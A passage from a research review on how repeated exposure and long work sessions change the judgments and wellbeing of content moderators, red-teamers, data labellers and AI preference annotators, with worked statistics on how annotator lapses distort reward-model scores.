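Murmu's account suggests that her feelings changed, but her decisions may not have. A moderator who no longer feels disgust can still recognise a severed limb and apply the rule against showing one. Repeated exposure could plausibly change a moderator's judgment in four ways, each of which would affect the moderator's record differently.

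| Change | What happens | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The same material seems less severe | Fewer removals, both correct and mistaken |
| Sensitisation | The same material seems more severe | More removals, both correct and mistaken |
| Avoidance | The moderator looks away sooner or removes an item to get rid of it | Shorter viewing of disturbing items, and more mistakes on those that need a close look |
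| Altered belief | A false claim seems truer after repetition | Fewer removals of familiar false claims |

If removing an item counts as a "yes" response, habituation raises the criterion (c) and sensitisation lowers it, while sensitivity (d′) can stay the same. Avoidance is more likely to reduce d′, because the moderator has less evidence to judge. Avoidance could be mistaken for practice because both make people faster, but practice should also speed up decisions on harmless items.

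### Habituation and sensitisation

Much of the evidence that moderators habituate is testimony. It includes accounts like Murmu's and a 2022 qualitative study by Bharucha and colleagues, who asked moderators how their startle response to content had changed since they started the job. The study is listed in a research library kept by TSPA, a professional association for people in this field. Such studies describe how moderators feel, but can't show whether moderators come to rate the same image as less severe.

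*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) did measure ratings, though by ordinary internet users. Participants rated online comments and then reported their past experiences with toxic content. People who had witnessed it online had 0.78 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic, and people who had been targets of it had 1.48 times the odds. If someone with neither experience rated half of the comments as toxic, a witness would rate about 44% as toxic and a target about 60%.

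The order of the questions affects how to interpret these results. People who call many things toxic are also more likely to say they have witnessed toxic content or been targeted by it. This could partly explain why targets gave higher ratings, but not why witnesses gave lower ones, since it would raise their ratings too. But witnesses may differ from other people in age or time spent online, and casual exposure is a poor guide to the effects of full-time moderation.

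Annotators can also become more sensitive. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes labelling examples of antithesis, in which a writer rejects one idea to introduce another. One annotator found the construction more annoying with each encounter, so the researchers included repeated items to measure drift. They also propose varying how many examples people see before the test items. The same design would suit disturbing material, although irritation with a figure of speech may develop differently from a reaction to violence.

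That project also shows the risk of comparing new moderators with experienced ones. Four people judged whether each of 151 examples attacked a position nobody held, and one counted seven such cases while another counted 42. When individuals differ this much, an experienced group could look habituated just because its members were more lenient to begin with. Having the same people rate the same items before and after months of exposure would avoid this problem.

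### Repeated false claims

The best experimental evidence that exposure changes moderators' judgments concerns belief. People tend to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 199 TaskUs moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated 16 headlines about COVID-19 for how interesting they were. After filling in questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones.

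The moderators judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Repetition raised belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount, so the moderators became more likely to accept a claim but not noticeably worse at telling true claims from false ones.

In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, some first rated the headlines for accuracy and others rated how interesting they were. Repetition raised belief in false headlines by 0.09 points on the rating scale among those who first rated interest. The effect was 0.15 points lower among those who first rated accuracy, so repetition no longer increased their belief. The researchers found the same protection in larger samples of the general public in both countries.

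General warnings seem to help less. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations when people were warned beforehand that some claims might be false, and 0.44 when they were not. This difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for judging each claim than for giving a reminder at the start of a shift.

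Moderators who check posts for nudity or threats have no reason to ask whether the claims in them are true, so their job may resemble the first rating task more than the protective one. The experiments were also much milder than the job, because people saw each headline once and judged it again within the same sitting. Lin and colleagues cite a report in The Verge of moderators who came to doubt parts of the Holocaust after reviewing conspiracy theories. Those accounts describe a far larger change than the experiments measured, but there is no comparison group to show what caused it.

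### Blurring and greyscale

If exposure causes harm, showing moderators less of each image should help, as long as they can still judge it. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested this in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* by asking crowd workers to classify nine images each as sexual, graphic or safe. Some saw the originals, and some saw images with a fixed blur. Others started with a strong blur and could reduce it with a slider, clear small areas permanently by clicking, or clear them temporarily by hovering.

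| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur (percentage points) | "Would feel emotionally drained" | "Would feel burned out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 | 30% | 32% |
| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 | 19% | 16% |
| Slider | −4.5 | 36% | 36% |
| Click to reveal | −1.6 | 51% | 46% |
| Hover to reveal | +0.4 | 18% | 21% |

People using the hover design were about as accurate as those who saw the original images, and they expected to feel significantly less exhausted by the work. A strong fixed blur reduced expected exhaustion by a similar amount but made many images impossible to classify correctly. People who had to click to reveal an image expected more exhaustion than those who saw the originals, perhaps because it took so many clicks.

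The percentages imply only 30 to 38 people per design, so the study could have missed a small loss of accuracy. The slider's 4.5-point loss, for example, was not statistically significant, but it would matter to a team that reviews thousands of images a day. Das and colleagues also measured wellbeing in several ways, and most comparisons showed no significant difference. For the exhaustion questions, people had to imagine doing this work as a job, though they had seen only nine images, three of them harmless.

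In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested similar changes with moderators at Google, using real review queues (*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*). Viewing images in greyscale improved the moderators' mood, and they still identified the most violent images effectively. They could switch back to colour when they needed it, for example to tell blood from another dark liquid.

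Blurring irritated the Google moderators. Das and colleagues attribute this to the moderators being unable to remove the blur, but elsewhere they write that moderators could see the original image by hovering. If hovering was available, the professionals disliked a design much like the one that did best with crowd workers. The extra step may have bothered the professionals more because they review hundreds of images a day, while the crowd workers reviewed only nine.

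Similar filters exist for video. According to *HateBuffer* (2025), moderators who watched blurred or greyscale videos were about as accurate as those who watched the originals. A filter that turned videos into cartoons reduced negative emotions, but *HateBuffer* does not report that it preserved accuracy.

The greyscale experiment was therefore more realistic, while the hovering experiment compared accuracy and exhaustion more clearly. Neither shows whether less vivid images prevent harm over months or keep severity ratings stable.

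### Why a daily rest may not be enough

*Awe versus Aww* tested changes to moderators' breaks instead of the content. More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 made-up social media posts and saw pictures of baby animals or awe-inspiring landscapes during their breaks. The pictures did little good, and the longer people had worked as moderators, the more negative their experience was. Savio and colleagues add that moderators with at least two years in the job reported more stress with the pictures.

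The researchers think negative emotions had accumulated and cancelled most of the benefit. This would fit with the stable scores at TaskUs if the harm takes longer to appear than about 14 months, when the last survey there took place. However, experienced moderators may also have started out in worse conditions or reviewed worse material.

An effect that fades slowly could build up despite daily rest. Suppose each working day adds one unit of some effect, and each night removes a fixed share of the total. If a night removes 85%, as sleep does with sleep pressure, the total at the end of a day never exceeds about 1.2 units. If a night removes only 1%, the total reaches about 63 units after 100 consecutive working days, and a week off would then remove only about 7% of it. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured such a rate for moderators.

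In the second case, the moderator's judgments would be almost the same before and after lunch, so a study of one shift would show no problem. Rest may also not reverse the change in judgment. A moderator who has learned to compare each video with the worst ones they have seen will still remember those after a weekend off.

Disturbing images can also interfere with sleep. GIZ lists insomnia among the harms to moderators, and Murmu still dreams about the images some nights. Lost sleep increases lapses in attention, so exposure could make moderators less accurate even if their view of what counts as severe never changed.

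### People who test and rate unsafe AI output

Red-teamers try to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the weakness. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares their work with content moderation. Both involve repeated exposure to disturbing content, but a moderator reviews existing material, whereas a red-teamer has to think of ways to produce it. This may mean playing an abuser in a long conversation with the system. Afterwards, the red-teamer documents the output and how harmful it could be, then starts again.

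This role-playing may carry mental health risks that studies of moderators would miss. *When Testing AI Tests Us* recounts that four red-teamers from Meta asked the audience at the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention to "be kind to your red teams". If habituation led red-teamers to describe the same output as less harmful, a developer comparing their reports over several months might also think the system had become safer.

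Other workers only rate the output. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers asked annotators of toxic text how the work affected their wellbeing compared with similar tasks without such language. About 30% said it affected them "much more" negatively and 32% "a bit more", while 26% saw no difference and 11% said it affected them less. Annotators usually answered several times, about once every 2 hours and 45 minutes of work. The researchers counted each person's most negative answer, so the percentages show how many felt worse at some point rather than on average.

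Some people do this work without having chosen it. The Siasat Daily describes Raina Singh, who joined a data annotation project to review short messages for scams. After six months, her employer moved her without notice to material that included child sexual abuse. When she raised concerns, she was told that her contract said "data annotation". 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* reports that data labelers in Kenya look at horrific content for many hours straight with few mental health resources.

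The tools these workers have largely come from content moderation. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who do safety work on AI, lists greyscale, blurred faces, muted audio and playing Tetris immediately after viewing. Most of these do little for someone who reads or writes abusive text. Developers have also begun to automate red-teaming, which could reduce exposure, but *AURA* raises concerns about whether automated tools find enough of the harms.

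*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends annotating hate speech for no more than three hours a day, with regular breaks and meetings where annotators can mention distress. It describes such precautions as enough to protect annotators' mental health. The survey evidence can't confirm that three hours is a safe limit, because Spence and DeMarco measured how often moderators saw distressing content. They found the most distress among those who saw it daily, as an annotator working three hours every day would.

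## Label quality over long sessions of data labelling

Most data labelling involves nothing disturbing, and monotony is the likelier problem. Workers describe photographs, sort tweets by mood or score recorded test answers. In the largest study of this kind of work, quality showed almost no change over time, although the researchers had expected it to fall sharply.

### Nine million labels on Mechanical Turk

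Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed about nine million pieces of work from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*. The work came from three projects about photographs. In the first, workers marked parts of an image and described each in a short phrase. In the second, they wrote and answered questions about images, and in the third, they checked other people's questions and answers, 50 at a time. Tasks took three or four minutes and paid about $6 an hour.

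The busiest fifth of workers completed about 90% of the tasks, and the top 1% of image describers worked an estimated 45 eight-hour days each. Hata and colleagues focused on people who had done at least 100 tasks, or five to seven hours of work, and compared their accuracy at the start and end of their time on the project.

| Project | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
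|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

For the two writing projects, accuracy is the share of a worker's output that a majority of other workers judged true. For the checking project, it is how often a worker's vote matched the majority of three votes. The majority was a good standard because it matched the researchers' own judgment on 98.2% of 1,000 items.

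Individual workers' accuracy rose or fell by about three percentage points on average, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so the group averages hardly changed. The drop in accuracy on image descriptions looks larger when measured by the error rate, which rose from 2.1% to 3.4%, but Hata and colleagues did not consider it significant.

Accurate descriptions can still take little effort, so the researchers measured the share of two-word sequences that differed between consecutive tasks. It fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. About 7% of describers and 2% of question writers eventually submitted near-identical phrases that would suit almost any image. Decision fatigue would predict this shift towards easy answers, but workers who had simply found a formula that earned the payment would do the same.

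Early accuracy was a good predictor of later accuracy. Among question writers with at least 200 tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points from guessing the overall average for everyone. A model that used the first 200 tasks and allowed for a brief learning period reduced the error to 1.4 points. This figure understates the error because, for anyone who did fewer than about 220 tasks, the first 200 include some of the tasks the model is supposed to predict.

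The prediction works because workers differed more from one another in accuracy than each of them changed over the project. It would work nearly as well even if everyone's accuracy fell by a few points during each session.

### Why these averages can hide a decline

Hata and colleagues measured time by each worker's "lifetime", the period from their first task on a project to their last. The median worker describing images did 349 tasks, about 23 hours of work, and workers typically stayed for several weeks. Their first and last tasks were therefore done on different days, not in a single session.

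Suppose a worker does 300 tasks in 20 one-hour sessions, and accuracy falls steadily from 92% to 84% in each session. The first and last tenths of the worker's tasks each cover two full sessions and average 88% accuracy, so comparing them shows no decline, even though accuracy falls eight points during every session.

Workers could also stop whenever they liked, and Hata and colleagues suggest that people took breaks or left when they felt tired. If so, the data contain little work by tired people. The 100-task minimum makes this problem worse because it leaves out anyone who found the work exhausting and gave up after an hour. The minimum excluded about three-quarters of the image describers and around 95% of the workers on the other two projects.

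In their own experiment, the researchers assigned 1,134 workers to checking tasks that required a score of either 70% or 96% on questions with known answers. Only some workers could see their scores. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so the lower standard did not make people less careful. But of the 267 workers who needed 96% and could see their score, 200 stopped once they fell below it. The experiment concerned the risk of rejection, not tiredness, but it shows that average quality can stay high because people who are struggling stop working.

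An earlier study, *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (Marcus, Wu and colleagues, 2011), has the same weakness. Workers on the same website judged whether two photographs showed the same celebrity. People who did more tasks were slightly more accurate, but the amount of work explained less than 3% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.028). The study compared workers with each other and did not follow anyone over time, so the result could simply mean that people who were good at the task kept going.

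Accuracy was also a poor measure for that task, as it is whenever targets are rare. Only 30 of the 900 pairs matched, so missing 22% of the matches, as the average worker did, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Ten weeks of Setswana tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a steep decline in a much smaller project. After some training, three students who were native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge, in seven batches of about 500. Agreement among them fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

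These figures are values of Randolph's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement. With five labels, kappa is (P − 1/5)/(1 − 1/5), where P is the probability that two annotators give a tweet the same label. Two of the students therefore agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

The students also began to give the same label to more tweets in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot", or labelling without much thought.

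A change in the mix of labels could also explain longer runs of the same label. If labels come in random order, the average run length is 1/(1 − S), where S is the sum of the squared shares of each label. A student who calls 45% of tweets neutral, 40% negative and 15% positive averages runs of about 1.6. If the shares change to 60%, 30% and 10%, the average rises to about 1.9, even if the student considers every tweet carefully. One label can also influence the next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found clear evidence in three datasets that people become more or less likely to repeat the label they have just given.

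Working faster does not seem to have caused the disagreement. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

Agreement depended much more on whether the students labelled a tweet at around the same time.

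| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. But three people who reach the same tweet within a minute of one another may well be in the same room. The software hid their labels from each other, but they could still have discussed difficult tweets. If they did, those discussions inflated agreement in the early batches, and part of the later decline is a return to the normal level.

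University deadlines may also have affected agreement. The work ran from 14 March to 24 May. Agreement fell most steeply, from 0.82 to 0.64, in the fifth batch, which coincided with end-of-quarter tests and assignments. The seventh batch took a month and overlapped with preparations for the end of the semester. Students with exams coming up may have put less effort into labelling, even if they were rested.

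Time on task is an especially poor explanation for the disagreement. At nine seconds a tweet, a batch takes only about 75 minutes, and the students split later batches into more sessions with longer rests between them. If long sessions had caused the disagreement, it should have eased. A more plausible cause is something that builds up over weeks, such as the students losing interest or coming to interpret the rules differently from one another.

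Quality can also change over a project without anyone tiring. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), quality fell because the participants changed, with those recruited later passing fewer quality checks and taking longer in training. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator called 5.6% of passages from the newest papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch. The second batch also came after the researchers had analysed the first, so knowing the results could have influenced the annotator.

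### Measurements within a session

Few researchers have measured how label quality changes within a single session. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which simulates annotators' working days, reports finding no values in the literature for how fatigue affects performance on particular tasks. It therefore assumes a loss, such as 2% at each of several thresholds during the day.

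The best evidence comes from language testing, where examiners can mix in answers whose correct scores they already know. In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014), 72 raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, including 5,446 with known scores. The raters worked under four schedules that differed in hours per day and in how long they scored without a break.

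Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The most accurate and consistent group worked a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions. This is good evidence that the schedule matters, because the raters were doing a real scoring job and the researchers could check their answers. However, average performance on each schedule does not show when in a session accuracy began to fall.

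In *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks* (Mahshanian and Shahnazari, 2020), four experienced teachers each scored 28 English essays from 0 to 9 and wrote comments on them in a single session of about three hours without a break. Two teachers went through the essays in one order and two in reverse, so the eight essays that came first for one pair came last for the other. Early and late scores can therefore be compared fairly, assuming the published averages follow each teacher's own order.

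One group of eight essays averaged 4.7 points when teachers read them at the start of the session and 7.0 when they read them at the end. The number of comments per essay fell from 21.6 to 14.3. The other essays also got higher scores late in the session, though for another group of eight the difference was only half a point.

If the "target" is a fault in the essay, the more generous scores are consistent with the stricter criterion found in vigilance experiments and mammogram reading. Most of the teachers' comments pointed out faults, and essays with fewer comments got higher scores (correlation −0.69). In this sense, the teachers reported fewer targets as time passed, much as observers of Mackworth's clock did. The results do not show whether the teachers missed the faults or noticed them and did not bother to write them down.

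There were only four teachers, so one or two could have produced much of the effect. The essays had no known correct scores, so the early marks may have been too harsh rather than the late ones too generous. No one took a break, so the study could not show whether rest would restore the earlier standard. Three of the teachers said that tiredness had made them more lenient, but the interviewers had asked them specifically about that effect.

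Mahshanian and Shahnazari also describe a 2011 study by Drave, in which three raters scored essays on a computer for four hours. The raters said they were tired, but their scores showed no effect of fatigue. These raters only had to enter a number from 1 to 5, whereas the teachers also had to write comments. In an older experiment by Bendig, students rated their preferences for 20 minutes without becoming less reliable, but the task may have been too short and easy to tire anyone.

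| Work | Length | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring spoken English (Ling and colleagues) | Four schedules with different shift and session lengths | Accuracy and consistency | Better with shorter shifts or sessions |
| Scoring essays and writing comments (Mahshanian and Shahnazari) | About 3 hours | Scores and number of comments | Scores rose, comments fell |
| Scoring essays on screen (Drave) | 4 hours | Scores | No clear change |
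| Rating preferences (Bendig) | 20 minutes | Reliability | No clear change |
| Rating web pages for Bing (Thomas and colleagues) | Varied | Average score | Rose by day, fell at night |

Only Ling and colleagues compared judgments with known correct scores, so only their results can show a loss of accuracy. Differences between the tasks could also explain the conflicting results, because a rater who must listen to an answer or explain a mark has more opportunities to save effort than one who only enters a number.

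### Practice and the order of items

People get better at a labelling task with practice, but they also tire of it. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that the time needed to label a tweet drops over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session. Its analysis stops at 50 tweets per annotator, partly to avoid the effects of fatigue. This is sensible for a study of difficulty, but it discards the later labels, which could show a decline in quality.

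The effects of practice and fatigue on accuracy can cancel out in an average. For example, a new annotator might lose two points of accuracy to fatigue every half-hour but gain as many from practice.

| Half-hour | Accuracy without fatigue | Loss from fatigue | Recorded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 84% | 0 points | 84% |
| 2nd | 88% | 2 points | 86% |
| 3rd | 90% | 4 points | 86% |
| 4th | 90% | 6 points | 84% |

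A new annotator can score 84% in both the first and last half-hour of a session, even though fatigue is causing six extra errors in every 100 labels by the end, because the skill they gain during the session offsets the fatigue. An experienced annotator who starts at 90% and tires at the same rate would fall to 84%, because they have nothing left to learn. If the new annotator keeps the skill overnight, they will start the next session at 90%, and the rise from 84% shows how much fatigue had lowered their accuracy.

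Practice probably affected the Mechanical Turk results too. Hata and colleagues found that workers' average time per check fell from 4.5 seconds to 3.4, a sign that they were still becoming more skilled or efficient. Accuracy could therefore have stayed steady because some improvement offset some decline.

Practice keeps improving accuracy for longer on some tasks than on others. In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), 20 teachers scored spoken answers before training and then in three sessions of 100 answers each. Training brought their scores closer to the reference scores and to one another's, but further experience seemed to add little. Gains from practice are therefore less likely to hide a decline in accuracy among raters like these.

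The order of items can also change labels, even without fatigue or learning. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that people's judgments depended on item order. *Hear Me Out* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged how relevant documents were to a search. Those who started with irrelevant documents gave higher scores overall than those who started with relevant ones, perhaps because later documents looked good by comparison.

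The order of questions about a single item can affect how annotators label it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when a question about offensive language preceded it. A seven-point change between early and late labels would be easy to mistake for fatigue. Showing each annotator the items in a different random order averages out differences between the items, but comparison with earlier items could still affect later labels.

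### Employees who can't leave

Average label accuracy may fall more on fixed shifts than on Mechanical Turk because tired annotators on a shift have to keep labelling. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators stay 90% accurate for four hours, while the other 30 fall to 80% after two. If the tired annotators can leave and do, average accuracy in the third hour is still 90%. If they have to stay, it drops to 87%, even though each annotator tires the same way in both cases.

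Hata and colleagues draw a similar contrast with US Air Force personnel, whose mental performance and physical condition kept deteriorating during long mandatory shifts. The same explanation could account for why the English mammogram readers' d′ stayed steady.

But workers who are free to stop may still not rest enough. Hata and colleagues cite research on data entry in which people misjudged how long a break they needed and so performed worse afterwards. Workers paid per task also lose money when they rest, so they may continue while tired. Hourly employees have less reason to rush and may be better trained, which could offset some of the effect of having to stay.

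A fair test would give similar people the same labelling work and randomly assign them either to work a fixed shift or to stop when they chose. Researchers would have to include the labels of those who stopped early, because people who choose to keep working into the fourth hour may differ from those who stop.

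## How far the evidence applies to preference annotators

Preference annotators in 2026 are less free to take breaks than the Mechanical Turk workers, who could stop when they felt tired, but freer than employees on a fixed shift. Many are contractors who can stop at any time but may find no work left when they come back.

### Who compares AI responses in 2026

AI developers buy much of this work from companies that recruit people with professional training. One of these companies, Mercor, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 for clients that have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. By September 2026 its network had grown to more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. The same article puts average pay for AI trainers at $31 an hour,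 with $12 to $25 for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals. Pay was lower in a survey of 160 American data workers for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, where the median was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week.

Comparing or rating responses is only part of what these contractors do. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on AI trainers, follows a contractor, Katya. On her first project, she wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, and each task took hours. On her next, she judged real conversations between users and a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

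*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes similar work on ChatGPT conversations, in which contractors score each answer from 1 to 7 and explain the score. One of them called the work fairly repetitive and the guidelines changeable, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*.

Time limits are common. More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A contractor called Victoria told the news site Bianet that her client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over. Her work then fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. In the survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks.

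This irregular supply of tasks makes sessions hard to define. Between tasks, Victoria kept refreshing her screen in case another appeared, which gave her a break from judging but little rest. Katya had just lost a project without warning, so when the next one started on a Sunday evening, she worked until she had to sleep.

### Does the work share the features that cause decline?

The evidence from radiologists, judges and laboratory volunteers applies to preference annotators only if annotation shares the features that make performance decline in those other tasks, the decline changes which response annotators choose, and the changed choices still affect the data after quality control and averaging.

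Vigilance research is a poor match for preference annotation because annotators record a judgment on every pair instead of waiting for a rare signal. In the laboratory, people miss signals mainly because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them, and this shift has little opportunity to affect annotators. Their constant choosing is closer to the work that decision fatigue is supposed to affect.

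However, vigilance research is more relevant when annotators search responses for rare faults, such as one invented court case in 800 words of legal advice. An annotator who has found nothing wrong for two hours may check less carefully, and then prefer the response with the invented case because it reads better.

**Memory load** is weak support for comparing annotation to vigilance tasks. An annotator can look back and forth between two short answers on one screen. With two long answers, the annotator has to remember the first while reading the second, and may also have to remember a rubric that changed last week. But Parasuraman and Davies expected comparisons from memory to reduce sensitivity only at a pace far faster than anyone can read two responses, and most of the recent experiments found little or no loss even at that pace.

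Pacing can strengthen or weaken the comparison with vigilance tasks. An annotator without a timer can spend longer on difficult pairs, much like the mammogram readers in the English screening trial, who showed no clear loss of sensitivity. A strict timer removes that option, which makes the comparison more plausible, but it also hurries people who have just started work. If labels are poor from the first minute, the cause is time pressure, and a break will not help.

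The difference in **stakes** doesn't favour either comparison. A radiologist's missed cancer may lead to a patient's death, while one preference label among thousands has no visible effect. Low stakes could make attention fade sooner, as opportunity cost theories predict, but they could also lead people to make little effort throughout. In International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, a contractor who has trained models for several firms admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output, with no suggestion of tiredness.

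**Missing ground truth** also favours neither. As with parole rulings and prescriptions, it makes decline harder to measure but gives no reason to expect a decline. It is likely to affect the annotator only indirectly, because a company without correct answers can give little feedback, and feedback reduced the decrement in some laboratory studies.

The comparison with decision fatigue is also limited because annotators may have no default option. Unlike a parole board, an annotator who must choose A or B cannot leave things as they are. The easy choice might be "about the same", the longer response, or the one on the left. Even when triage nurses had a plausible default, the Swedish test found no sign that they chose it more often when tired.

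Annotators can also save effort by letting an AI system choose for them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors lost their jobs for doing this. One former contractor, quoted by International Business Times, said they had "just needed a little boost". These accounts show that some annotators look for ways to save effort, but not that they do so more often late in a session.

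Lapses are the kind of decline most likely to carry over to preference annotation. They increased in many laboratory tasks and after lost sleep, and they do not depend on rare targets. A growing reliance on easy rules is plausible but less well supported. The closest measurement comes from the Setswana project, where Abdulmumin and colleagues found a rise in long runs of identical labels. In a preference task, the equivalent would be repeatedly choosing the left-hand response. If the software shuffles the positions, that habit has the same effect on the data as choosing at random.

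### Direct measurements

Very few researchers have measured decline in preference annotation itself. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) gives what appears to be the only hourly rate of decline. Fifteen professional annotators compared pairs of AI responses in three groups of five. One group picked a response, another used a five-point scale, and the third set sliders for how much they supported and opposed each response. "Quality degradation" was 0.08 an hour for picking a response, 0.06 for the scale and 0.03 for the sliders.

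These numbers are close to meaningless because Du does not define quality, session length or the margin of error. If quality meant self-agreement, which was 0.73 over a week in the group that picked a response, a loss of 0.08 an hour would reduce it to chance in less than three hours. That decline would be far larger than any in the better studies of labelling. If quality meant something else, the rate cannot be compared with those studies' results.

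The small groups are a problem even if the measure was sound. Four annotators who lost 0.03 an hour and one who lost 0.28 would also average 0.08, so a single person could account for the whole difference between formats. An annotator who labelled all 3,000 pairs at 45 seconds each would have needed about 38 hours. In that case the hourly rate must combine many sessions, and Du does not explain how.

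*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence that annotators are inconsistent, but does not show that they become less consistent as they work. It uses two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, the same annotator's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful prompts were, 29% of scores for differently worded prompts with the same meaning were more than 15 points apart.

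Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They judged that in 25 cases, including "Hello", the person had no real preference to report. In 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, depending on what came to mind. Four looked like confusion about the task or careless reading, the category closest to a lapse. These are the researchers' interpretations of the scores, and a lapse could also explain a strange score for "Hello".

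In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that annotators' inconsistency is not simply noise that averages out.

However, random answers could produce some of this difference. Suppose attentive annotators give harmful prompts an average of 80, while random answers average 50. People who answered at random 44% of the time would average about 67, or 13 points lower. People who pass attention checks are unlikely to guess that often, so lapses are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Annotators who score nearly everything close to 100 also can't contradict themselves by much, so they will look consistent as well as strict.

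In the study, annotators' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural characteristics explained little of their inconsistency. The main analyses do not include time on task or position in a session, so they do not show whether the contradictory scores came early or late in a session.

Other repeated judgments suggest that consistency depends heavily on the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one response "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The sample was small, so the difference could be due to chance, but close calls are plausibly less stable. A tired annotator can also fall back on an easy rule more readily when the call is close.

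For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, in the opposite order, and every new rating was within one point of the old one. This is a lenient standard, since two random ratings would meet it 52% of the time. Annotators may also be more consistent when rating similarity than when judging which response is better.

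### What lapses do to a reward model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe careless annotation with a simple model, which also fits lapses. An annotator considers a share η of comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. If careful annotators prefer response A with probability p, the recorded share is

ηp + (1 − η)/2

If annotators lapse and choose at random on 10% of comparisons, a response they would otherwise choose 80% of the time is chosen 0.9 × 80% + 5%, or 77%, of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two responses' reward scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it shrinks from ln(80/20) = 1.39 to ln(77/23) = 1.21, and it shrinks more when the true preference is stronger.

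| True preference for A | Recorded preference with 10% lapses | True gap | Fitted gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 80% | 77% | 1.39 | 1.21 | 13% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 2.94 | 2.25 | 23% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 4.60 | 2.77 | 40% |

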